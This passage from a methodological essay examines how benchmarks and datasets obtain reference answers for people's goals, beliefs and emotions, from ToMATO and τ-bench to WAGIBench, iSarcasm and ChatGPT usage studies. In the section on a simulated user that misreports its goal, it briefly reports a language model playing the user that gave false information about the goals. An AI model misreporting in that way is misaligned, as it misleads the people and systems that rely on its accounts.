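Models of this size are unlikely to understand other minds almost perfectly. Soubki and Rambow conclude that SimpleToM and BigToM are easier than the other two, probably because their stories contain patterns that reveal the answers.

The experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular large model used it. The small models were trained on thousands of stories from the same source, while the large models were mostly tested without such training. The survey's correlation rests on only 16 studies, and where a study had not tested people, Soubki and Rambow had to guess whether its models had outperformed them. The survey covers models from early 2025 and before, so newer ones may well beat people on the harder data sets too. Training a small model is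 still an easy way to test for shortcuts, and a very high score is a good reason to search the stories for giveaways before citing the results.

### Characters played by language models

Characters in short stories have few thoughts, and most of those concern where things are. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) got a wider range of thoughts by having the language model Llama 3 play both parts in hundreds of conversations, such as one in which a person tries to persuade another. Each character had its own goal and personality. Before each line, Llama 3 wrote the speaker's thought in a bracketed sentence beginning, for example, with "I feel" or "I think that he feels". Software removed this sentence before the other character saw the line.

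The bracketed thoughts became the reference answers. Each question shows the whole conversation without these thoughts and asks, for example, what one character wanted when saying a particular line. The correct option is the character's thought at that moment, and the three wrong options are the same character's thoughts at other points. The final set has about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations. People answered 87.3 per cent correctly, and the best of nine models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, answered 77.9 per cent correctly. All nine models are now well out of date.

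Shinoda and colleagues explain that collecting thoughts from real people raises problems of cost, privacy and accuracy, citing Nisbett and Wilson on the last. But a bracketed thought is also a kind of self-report. Its main advantage is that the model writes it just before the spoken line, so it can shape what the character says. As the paper describes the procedure, however, the record kept for each character from turn to turn contains only the spoken lines, so a thought at line three need not influence line five, even though people's intentions usually last longer than that.

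The researchers also removed questions whose intended answer did not look right to human annotators and to another model, GPT-4o mini. This is sensible, because nobody could infer thoughts that leave no trace in a conversation. But the 87.3 per cent therefore applies only to thoughts that outsiders had already found readable. It is unknown how often people could read a character's thoughts without that selection.

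### Customers with hidden instructions

A more practical test gives a simulated user a goal and has an AI agent try to fulfil it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 165 such tasks for customer-service agents, 115 in a shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent never sees.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent must find out what she wants, discover that returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, tell her both figures and process the return. Software checks the shop's database at the end. The agent passes if the return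 is the only change and its messages included both amounts.

This makes grading quick and consistent, but it works only if each set of instructions leads to exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions to ensure this. If the instructions did not mention a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, so the researchers added a preference. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those that agents rarely solved. The final instructions specify exactly what each customer wants, including what they would settle for. Slovic's experiments suggest that many real customers would decide only when the agent asked.

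A pass or fail also depends on much more than the inference. An agent may understand Mei perfectly but fail because it enters the wrong order number. It may also pass after doing something improper, such as returning the bottle without waiting for her to confirm. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. They could also measure consistency, because the hidden goal stays the same while the simulated customer's wording varies. GPT-4o had only about a 25 per cent chance of completing the same shop task eight times out of eight.

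Later tests make the customer's part more demanding. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), simulated users in UserBench start with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually, and those in τ²-bench can use tools themselves. *EgoBench* (2026) adds video filmed from the user's point of view, and its simulated user includes an evaluator meant to keep its replies consistent with its goal. This suggests that simulated users don't reliably follow their instructions without a check.

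### A simulated user that misreports its goal

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) consider people who leave part of their goal unsaid because they misunderstand what a system knows or can do. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, leaving the customer overdrawn.

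To create cases with known answers, the researchers took 500 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing a satellite. Each has a goal made up of several facts, for example that block 5 is on block 1, block 3 is on block 4 and the robot is holding block 2. They removed some of these facts from the robot's copy of the goal. They then gave language models the incomplete goal, descriptions of the actual problem and of the problem as the person imagined it, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. The models had to list the complete goal.

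Qwen3.5-27B did best on problems about planetary rovers, where it identified 75 per cent of the missing facts and gave the complete goal, with nothing added, in 52 per cent of cases. On the satellite problems, Gemma-4-26B identified 30 per cent of the missing facts and got 4 per cent of the goals completely right. Both models score higher (88 and 47 per cent) on a looser measure, the share of all goal facts identified, partly because it credits them for repeating facts they had just read. If a goal has four parts and the robot already knows two, a model that only repeats those two scores 50 per cent.

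In a second experiment, the models could ask questions before answering. A version of DeepSeek-R1 played the person and was given the full list of goals. Asking questions raised Gemma's share of completely correct goals on the block-stacking problems from 11 to 47 per cent, but Qwen's share on the rover problems fell from 52 to 37 per cent. DeepSeek often listed the goals outright, which left little to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that there were no goals beyond those already listed.

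The reference answers came from the original problems, so DeepSeek's false answers did not affect them. The false answers did affect the evidence, so a model that believed its simulated user could lose points. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's decline it explains. After asking questions, Qwen also more often added facts that were not part of the goal.

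Even an accurate plan may not identify the goal. Suppose a person's plan ends with the robot placing block 3 on block 4. At that point block 3 is on block 4, nothing is on top of block 3, and the robot's hand is empty. The person may have wanted all three or only the first, and the shortest plan is the same either way. A model that names only the first has made a reasonable inference, but it gets the problem wrong if the experimenter's goal includes the empty hand.

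### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

Two studies from 2026 used tasks from τ-bench to test whether simulated customers are good substitutes for people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first kept the agent, GPT-4o, the same and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0 per cent of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. The hidden goals were identical, so the nine-point difference came from how the two customers pursued them, or possibly from Sonnet 4.5 having seen the tasks in training.

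They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover every level of difficulty. In five trial runs of each task with a simulated customer, the agent had failed three of the tasks every time, completed three once, and so on up to three it had completed all five times. Its success rate with simulated customers on this set was therefore 50 per cent by design, about five points higher than the 45.2 per cent it achieved with American participants. Because of how the tasks were selected, the 45.2 per cent is not comparable with the 67 to 76 per cent above.

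The differences at particular levels are larger. On the tasks that had failed every time in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants. Some of that improvement is luck, because a task that normally succeeds one time in five has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). Tasks chosen because they failed five times will therefore tend to do better at the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60 to 39.0 per cent on moderately difficult tasks, although each level contains only three tasks.

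The averages also hide a difference between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of the white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. If a simulated customer's results matched those of the first group, they would overstate how well the agent served the second.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger comparison, of 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

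One reason is probably that simulated customers leave less to infer. They tend to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might just say they need help with a return and wait for a reply. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent contained polite wording, compared with 15 per cent. People were also more likely to complain. An agent that does well with such simulators has shown that it can act on a clearly stated intention, which is easier than working one out from a few impatient words. Telling simulators to be brief or difficult isn't enough to make them realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

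### When a participant does not follow the instructions

People in both studies were playing a part, which weakens the comparison in one respect. Unlike real customers, who know firsthand what they want, participants had to read their goals on a screen and could overlook a line.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the human customer alone in 62 per cent of cases and the simulated customer alone in 40 per cent. They attribute the difference to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance, and present this as something that simulations miss. That is partly right, since real customers are ambiguous too. But suppose a participant playing Mei forgets about the pet bed and the chair, asks only to return the bottle and gets what he asked for. The agent fails the task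 because it never mentions the $41.64. The instructions no longer describe what this customer was trying to do, so the reference answer is wrong.

If the 45 conversations are typical of those with Americans, the customer alone caused the failure in about 34 of every 100 conversations (62 per cent of the 55 that failed). Grading the agent against what those participants were really trying to get could then raise its success rate from 45 per cent to roughly 79 per cent at most. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because a better agent would have cleared up some of the misunderstandings by asking.

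The participants' opinions are further evidence that the two standards differ. Zhou and colleagues asked people afterwards whether the agent had completed their task. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the software had graded as failures, and in about 67 per cent of those graded as successes. If both figures count success in the same way, Cohen's kappa between the participants and the software is about −0.04, which means agreement no better than chance.

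The software was not necessarily wrong. Participants could not see the database, so they might not know that the agent had refunded the wrong card. Someone who had overlooked half the instructions would not notice if the agent left that half undone. Other researchers have found mistakes in some of the τ-bench tasks and in how they are graded. A participant can also reasonably count it as a success when the agent correctly refuses something the airline does not allow, or as a failure when the agent was right but gave them nothing. Whatever the causes, a task's hidden goal and the participant's satisfaction are separate reference answers, so an agent's score against one cannot replace its score against the other.

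### Acting out a goal in smart glasses

Assigning goals to people is more attractive when the evidence is hard to simulate, as video is. Meta would like smart glasses to infer what their wearer wants before the wearer asks. Training data for this is scarce because ordinary recordings of daily life are not labeled with the person's goals.

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 short scripts, which 348 participants acted out while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and then stands in front of another kind of object that they would like to recycle. The reference goal for this script is a web search for whether the second object can be recycled. Participants chose some details, such as the object. A language model generated the fictional calendars,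 messages and other phone data that accompany the recordings.

Three raters watched each recording and judged its quality, including whether the participant had followed the script. The researchers kept about 80 per cent of the recordings, 3,477 in all, and called the resulting test WAGIBench. Most studies do less to check compliance, but this check covers only what the participants did. Someone can put a bottle in a bin and pick up a polystyrene cup as instructed without caring whether the cup is recyclable. The script set the search as the goal, and nothing in the recording shows that the participant had that goal.

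To check whether the goals were correct, the researchers tested whether other people could guess them. Eleven raters who were new to the recordings answered multiple-choice questions about 584 of them. When the wrong options resembled the right one, the raters chose correctly 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. When the wrong options were less similar, the figures were 97 and 91 per cent.

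The result is good evidence that viewers can match these recordings to their scripts. It is weaker evidence that the goals are correct, for the same reason as the five strangers' judgments of the woman's messages: people can agree on a goal that nobody had. The test also over-represents intentions that are easy to read. The researchers wrote the scripts around visible or audible cues, rejected recordings in which those cues were unclear, and ran the human test only on recordings about which the earlier raters had agreed almost perfectly. They left out every recording that depended on phone data or the person's past behaviour, because people found that material hard to read. Any of these steps would have excluded a recording of someone picking up a polystyrene cup for a private reason.

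Comparing the 93 and 84 per cent is not quite fair either, because people heard the sound, while the models received only an automatic transcript of any speech. In one recording a man says he is looking for his keys, but the transcript is empty, so the models were missing the main clue to his goal.

### Several goals that fit the same video

The models did much worse without a list of options. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 55 per cent on the full data set. The researchers describe this as producing relevant goals 55 per cent of the time, but the score is an average that counts a "very relevant" goal as 1 and a "borderline relevant" one as 0.5, so the share of clearly relevant goals could be somewhat lower.

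The grader was another language model, which was given the reference goal and a description of the cues. Veerabadran and colleagues designed it to accept any relevant goal, not only the scripted one, because a single scene can fit several. To check its grades, they had people watch the videos and rate the models' suggestions without knowing the reference goal. When comparing two suggestions for the same video, the grader agreed with a human rater 76.8 per cent of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. The free-form score therefore mostly measures whether a suggestion would seem sensible to someone watching the video, and only indirectly whether it matches the scripted goal.

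Examples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench* page show how loose the connection between behavior and goal can be. In one, the wearer walks to the front door and looks at different pairs of shoes. Of the options given, only a search for the weather forecast makes sense, but without them one could just as well guess that the wearer wants new shoes. A model that suggested a reminder to buy shoes for the children received full marks. In another, the wearer takes a fish-oil capsule as a reminder goes off, and a model received full marks for proposing to check a lottery ticket, which looks like a plain grading error.

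These scores are for models from 2025. None of the eight models on the Stanford page is current, and today's systems would very likely do better. But a higher score would still come from the same carefully selected moments. The researchers started with 264 hours of video and kept 29, after rejecting poor recordings and cutting each of the others down to the part that mattered for its script. Software on real glasses would have to find the relevant part without this editing.

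The glasses would also have to recognise when the wearer wants nothing. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that every clip in WAGIBench has a goal, so the benchmark does not test this. Suppose that the glasses make a suggestion at each of 100 moments in a day, that the wearer wants help at five of them, and that the glasses identify the goal correctly in 84 per cent of those five cases. They would make about four useful suggestions and 96 useless ones.

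### Beliefs fixed by what a person could see

Experimenters can control what people see more easily than what they want. They can also use this control to set a belief, and it works for real people much as it does for Sally. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs searching for coloured boxes. One person walked through the rooms wearing a head camera, while the other directed them by voice using a deliberately incomplete map.

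For six of these conversations, two annotators watched the video and wrote down what each person believed, aimed to do and had agreed to do after each of 1,142 utterances. These records became the reference answers. Two annotators and three language models also did the same task from the transcript alone.

The video shows where the searcher was and what was in front of the camera, but the annotators have to infer what the searcher noticed. If a pink box is in view, they have to decide whether the searcher now believes there is a pink box in the room. Goals and commitments require even more interpretation. The annotators discussed their disagreements until none were left, so the final agreement of 100 per cent doesn't show how often they had differed. These reference answers are better described as well-informed judgements than as facts set by the experimenter.

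Some of these beliefs also cannot be inferred from a transcript. If the searcher sees the box and doesn't mention it, even a perfect reader of the transcript will record no new belief and be marked wrong. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recognise this problem, and their comparison with people who had only the transcript gives some idea of its size.

That comparison needs care because language models counted the discrepancies. Each model judged its own records, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, they found that many of the reported discrepancies were mistaken.

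| Who worked from the transcript | Discrepancies reported | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 187 | 98 |
| Gemma | 186 | 147 |
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |

Before the check, people appeared to do about as badly as Gemma and o3-mini. Afterwards, they had about a third fewer errors than either model. The new ranking is tentative because it comes from a single conversation and the check could not reveal discrepancies that a judge had missed. But the change shows that even with a careful reference answer, scores can be wrong if the judge making the comparison is unreliable. The 98 confirmed discrepancies also suggest that much of what looks like a failure to infer mental states comes from not having seen the rooms.

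### Making assigned goals more trustworthy

The man whose card says he has an interview at 9:30 is playing someone who intends to go to it. He doesn't expect to go to an interview himself, and intends to finish the study and collect his payment. The card describes the character's intention, so it is a good reference answer for the grader only if the man has understood the part and plays it as someone with that goal would.

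Testers can easily check a participant's understanding by asking him to put the goal into his own words before he starts, and to say afterwards what he had been trying to do. This check relies on self-report, but self-report should be more reliable here because the goal is recent, simple and not embarrassing. If his account differs from the goal on his card, the tester can drop the case or score it separately. Dropping too many cases skews the sample towards people who follow instructions carefully, who may also be the ones who express themselves most clearly.

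To check whether the evidence determines the goal, the tester could show the messages or video to several people, without answer options, and ask them to list every goal that would fit. If they list many, a system that names the assigned goal was probably lucky, and a better answer would be to say that it cannot tell or to ask for clarification. Such cases belong in the test as long as the scoring allows that answer. Removing them, as ToMATO and WAGIBench largely did, leaves a test on which confident guessing scores well.

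Realism is the hardest of the three to check because it requires a comparison with people pursuing their own goals. Acting can exaggerate the clues. For example, a man following a script announces that he can't find his keys, when alone in his kitchen he might look for them in silence. A participant with the instructions on screen may copy their wording into the chat. But role-players are not always subdued, and some in Zhou and colleagues' study complained angrily about airline fees they would never have to pay. How much the acting matters probably depends on the goal, and only observing what people do of their own accord would show the size of the effect.

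Assigned goals can provide labels for intentions that people would hide in a self-report. A man planning to stalk a colleague will not say so in a questionnaire, but a tester can ask a volunteer to play such a man and hide his purpose from the chatbot. However, the volunteer has presumably never stalked anybody, so he will write what he imagines a stalker would write. A language model that has learned the same stereotype could identify every volunteer and still miss real stalkers.

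## Outside annotators compared with the people they judge

Annotators may rely on stereotypes too, and their answers alone cannot show how often they misread people. Measuring that requires a second label from the person who wrote the message or made the search. Few data sets have one, because hiring annotators is usually much easier than reaching the people they judge.

### What eleven people were searching for

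Search engines have long had to interpret vague requests, as chatbots now do. Someone who types "photosynthesis" may want a diagram, a definition or a school textbook. *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared what searchers said they had wanted with what outsiders inferred from the query.

Eleven colleagues of the paper's authors, all academic scientists or PhD students, installed a browser plug-in that logged their Google searches. From time to time they labeled their own queries from the previous 48 hours on seven dimensions, 605 queries in all. Four of the authors then filled in the same form, with at least two judging each query.

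| What the label describes | Kappa between assessors | Kappa between assessors and searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the query | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Kind of result wanted, such as text or images | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Whether time or date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Whether the person wants information, a particular site or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |
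| Whether the authority of the source matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On six of the seven dimensions, the assessors agreed with one another more than with the searchers. Their agreement with one another about time would count as "moderate" on the usual scale, but their agreement with the searchers about it was not far above chance. The assessors could hardly recover the well-known classification in the fifth row, which Andrei Broder proposed in 2002.

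The queries contained little evidence of what the searchers wanted. The searchers wanted images for 33 queries, but none included a word such as "image" or "picture". Of the 90 queries the searchers rated as highly time-sensitive, only two included a word related to time. Two assessors who see "photosynthesis" will probably both say the searcher wants text, because they see the same word and have similar ideas about what people usually want.

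A simple model shows how this produces high agreement and low accuracy. Suppose a label has two equally common values, and the typical reading of a query matches what the searcher wanted 60 per cent of the time. Each assessor independently gives the typical reading 85 per cent of the time and the other one 15 per cent of the time. Two assessors then agree 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent, of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. An assessor agrees with the searcher 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 57 per cent, of the time, for a kappa of 0.14. These are almost exactly the figures for time sensitivity, though the real scale had four points and the match is partly luck.

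Now suppose better instructions stop the assessors from making slips. The kappa between them rises to 1, but their kappa with the searchers rises only to 0.20. Projects often train annotators until they agree. This removes carelessness and confusion about the categories, but it gives the annotators no new information about the person they are judging.

In this model, agreement between assessors limits their accuracy, because an assessor's kappa with the searchers cannot exceed the square root of the kappa between assessors. For the authority of the source, that limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. The assessors' kappa with the searchers was 0.10, which is higher than their 0.05 with one another but well below the limit. This can happen because comparing two assessors involves both assessors' slips, while comparing an assessor with a searcher involves only the assessor's. Low agreement is therefore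 evidence against a set of labels, though assessors who agree can still be wrong about what the searchers intended.

Some of the gap may come from how the two groups understood the form. The assessors helped write the paper, so they probably shared an understanding of terms such as "specificity" that the searchers lacked. The sample was also small and uneven. The searchers labeled an average of 55 queries each, with a standard deviation of 73, so a few people must have supplied a large share of the labels. Even so, Verberne and colleagues have good reason to recommend that researchers test systems against searchers' own labels where they can.

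### Sarcasm and lies

People don't usually write search queries for another person to interpret, but sarcasm normally works only if somebody recognises it. If Grice was right that speakers intend listeners to recognise their intentions, outside annotators should be better at identifying sarcasm than the intent behind a search query.

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones they had posted. Users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the sarcastic tweet plainly. One had thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the writer had berated the user in front of a large audience. Three annotators then judged by majority vote whether each tweet in a test set was sarcastic.

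| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 30 per cent of the tweets that their authors had intended as sarcasm (recall 0.70), and 45 per cent of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere (precision 0.55). Their F1 score was 0.616.

These counts give a kappa of 0.51 between the majority and the authors. Pairs of annotators agreed less with each other, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39. Most kinds of search intent show the reverse pattern. Part of the reason is that a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, which suggests that many of the annotators' mistakes were not shared. A project that rejected these labels because the annotators disagreed would have discarded a fairly good guide to what authors meant.

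The authors' labels have faults too. People chose their own examples, the oldest from 2008, and may have picked tweets they remembered as especially sarcastic. A linguist excluded tweets whose explanations were unclear, and such checks reduced the sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777. Authors did not have to explain their non-sarcastic tweets, so someone who had forgotten a joke could have submitted it as sincere. The annotators may have been right in a few of the 50 cases in the bottom left of the table.

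Oprea and Magdy also tested several sarcasm detectors from around 2018. The detectors had scored up to 0.874 F1 on older data sets, whose labels came from hashtags or annotators, but none scored above 0.364 on the writers' own labels. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the older data sets might be biased or too obvious. They may be right, but F1 also depends on how common sarcasm is. Always answering "sarcastic" would score 0.67 on a data set that is half sarcastic and 0.32 on this one, so scores would have fallen somewhat even if the labels were equally good.

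Hashtags can be an easy source of authors' labels, since a person who tags a tweet "#sarcasm" seems to be declaring an intention. Oprea and Magdy could retrieve 831 tweets from an older data set that had been tagged this way. Annotators who read them without the tag judged 58 per cent not to be sarcastic. Some of those tweets may have been about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and others may have needed the tag to make the sarcasm clear.

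A lie works only if the listener fails to recognise the intention behind it. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, studied this in online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances through private messages and often betray one another. Senders marked whether each message was truthful when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Of the 17,289 messages collected, about one in twenty was a lie, and recipients missed most of the lies.

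These recipients were far better placed to detect lies than ordinary annotators, because they knew the game, had dealt with the sender before and could lose territory by trusting the wrong person. If even they usually missed lies, a panel of strangers is unlikely to identify them reliably.

The senders' labels are unusually good for this purpose. Players recorded their intention when they acted on it, so they didn't have to rely on memory, and they had little reason to hide a lie from the researchers because the game allows lying. Their labels also distinguish a lie from an honest promise that the player later broke, which someone with only the record of moves could easily confuse.

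### What a post expressed and what its author felt

Emotions are harder to classify in this way, because people sometimes want to show them and sometimes reveal them by accident. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 writers in the United States. The writers labeled their own posts with as many emotions as applied, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six annotators labeled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 did the same task.

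The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's choices. The scores are macro averages, which give rare emotions the same weight as common ones.

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after merging the list into seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
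| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did better than people by finding more of the emotions that authors had ticked, but their precision was no higher than that of the demographically similar annotators. Demographic similarity gave annotators a small, statistically significant advantage, but someone of the same age, gender and race as the author still usually chose different emotions. Merging similar emotions, so that confusing admiration with joy no longer counted as a mistake, raised everyone's score but left a large gap.

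Majority voting may have made the human annotators look worse. With three annotators, an emotion counts only if at least two tick it. If each independently has a 40 per cent chance of noticing an emotion, the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35 per cent, which is lower than the chance for one annotator. Single annotators in the study had an average recall of 0.39 if they shared the author's demographics and 0.35 if they did not. Those figures use a different kind of average from the table, so the comparison is only suggestive. But adding annotators and taking a vote clearly isn't always an improvement.

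The models also agreed with one another more than the people did. But neither the models' vote nor the people's reached a kappa above about 0.45 with the authors on any single emotion. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have trouble with a post such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other mismatches came from Reddit discussions, where the annotators could not see the conversation the author was replying to.

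Authors were told to review their post and select the emotions they believed it expressed. They were not asked what they had felt. Someone who had been miserable on holiday could truthfully tick "joy" for a cheerful beach photograph. Authors and annotators were therefore answering nearly the same question about the same post, which ought to have made agreement easier. The results are good evidence that authors and readers interpret posts differently, but only indirect evidence about how well outsiders judge what people feel.

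The authors were also looking back on posts they had written between a day and a year earlier. Someone who rereads an angry post months later may have forgotten the mood but remember how the argument ended. In that respect, the author is a little like an outsider, though one who knows much more about the circumstances.

Nobody asked the writers to label their posts a second time, so the noise ceiling, the highest agreement with their labels that an annotator could be expected to reach, is unknown. With 28 options, the writers probably wouldn't choose exactly the same ones again.

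Two of the researchers looked for authors' labels that the post could not reasonably justify, and a third settled their disagreements. They flagged 9.2 per cent of the labels but kept them in the analysis. Some were probably careless clicks by people paid $2.50 for the whole task. But Li and colleagues were right to keep them, because an outsider's view that a label makes no sense is the kind of judgement the study was testing. Deleting the labels would have raised the annotators' scores by removing cases where authors and outsiders differed most.

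A study of feelings would do better to copy the Diplomacy design. When people post, it could ask them what they feel and, separately, what they want readers to notice. The two answers would often differ, and annotators might judge one accurately but not the other.

### Stories whose authors supply the answers

*Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* (Wang, Dsouza and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusual test of human mind-reading in which the correct answers come from people who lived through the events. People aged 17 and 18 wrote true stories about social situations and explained what was going on in the characters' minds. Then 1,733 participants aged 13 to 30 read ten of these stories and answered a question about each in their own words.

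In one story, a young woman with sensory needs visits a noisy Halloween attraction with her fingers in her ears. An actor playing a ferryman notices, slips her some earplugs and carries on in his raspy voice. Participants had to say why she appreciated that he stayed in character. The correct answer is that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs, which she already felt self-conscious about. Participants who answered that he kept the experience immersive for everyone else earned no point.

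The share of correct answers ranged from 16.1 to 58.3 per cent across the ten stories, with an average of 41 per cent. Most participants were wrong on six of them. Because the researchers wanted a difficult test, these figures don't measure how often people misread each other in ordinary life, but they do show the danger of treating the majority's answer as correct. If enough participants had preferred the explanation about immersion, an answer key based on consensus would have marked the woman wrong about her own experience.

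The authors' answers are most convincing when the question is about their own thoughts. A story can also include other people, and an author who explains why a friend walked out of a party is interpreting the friend. In those cases the test measures whether participants agree with someone who was there. That person had better evidence than the participants but could still be mistaken.

Marking the answers introduced another kind of agreement. Trained coders graded each answer as correct or not using a detailed rubric, and some drifted from the agreed criteria over time. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on sample answers matched the human grades 92.8 per cent of the time (kappa 0.83). This saves labour, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o could have worked out why the woman was grateful, because the rubric contained the explanation. The researchers leave open whether such models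 are good at inferring mental states or just at following a marking scheme.

### Systems graded by agreement alone

Most evaluations have no label from the person being judged. For example, viewers' guesses about whether a pedestrian means to cross the road serve as labels for driver-assistance software, and researchers commonly classify chatbot conversations by relying on people who read them afterwards.

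In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warmer chatbot personality changed how 9,586 new users behaved on a commercial platform. To see whether the effect depended on what users had come for, they sorted messages into task execution, socialising, knowledge exploration and messages with no clear content. Software grouped similar messages into 249 topics, and a language model described each topic and helped to assign it to a category. Every message in a topic received the same label. Messages that led the chatbot to produce a file, such as an image, went straight into task execution.

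To check the software's labels, two research assistants independently classified 1,600 first sessions without seeing them. The assistants agreed very closely (kappa = 0.842), and a third person helped settle disagreements. The software matched 83.9 per cent of the settled labels. Its error rate was almost the same for both personalities, at 16.3 and 16.0 per cent. A higher error rate for one personality could have created a false difference between them in the experiment.

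The researchers describe the result as evidence of high reliability, and it is. The labels' validity is harder to judge because nobody asked the users what they had wanted. For a message such as "Create a video with this photo", asking would probably have changed nothing. But each session's label came from the user's opening message, and the scheme counts "Good morning my friend" as socialising, even if the user was only being polite before requesting a slide deck. The scheme also places "Translate for me" under knowledge exploration and "How to talk to girls?" under socialising, although the first user might say they had a task to finish and the second that they wanted information. Two assistants applying the same definitions can agree on all of these labels without knowing how users saw their own requests.

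Repeating a measurement with the same model is an even narrower check. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models score 552 segments of Polish call-centre conversations on 213 measures, including callers' emotions, engagement and intentions. Each model scored every segment four times. Only 31 measures met the researchers' criteria.

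Scores for intentions were comparatively stable. For the eight intention measures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had intraclass correlations of at least 0.99 between single runs. GPT-4o averaged 0.78, but its least stable measure reached only 0.31, so a company that relied on one run of that measure would often be reacting to noise. Finding such measures is worthwhile because, as Krzemińska and colleagues rightly argue, a company can learn little about an individual caller from an unstable score.

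A stable score may still be wrong. Repeatability also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. The researchers set it to 0.3. A lower temperature would generally make the answers more alike without improving the model's understanding of callers.

They also compared the models with one another and treated agreement between them as a partial substitute for a test of validity. Li and colleagues' emotion study gives reason for caution, because its five models agreed with one another more than people did and still matched the authors poorly. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share expectations about what people mean, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

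The largest study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included OpenAI staff, had a language model classify a random sample of messages by topic, by whether they were for paid work, and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. David Deming, one of the researchers, calls this last classifier "a classifier of user intent" in his newsletter, forklightning. The team found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 to more than 70 per cent.

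According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers did not read users' messages, to protect their privacy. They therefore had to check the classifier on other conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, reports that human annotators labeled 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. By the square-root limit from the search example, a single annotator's judgement of quality could reach a kappa of at most about 0.36 with the users' own, and the real figure could be much lower.

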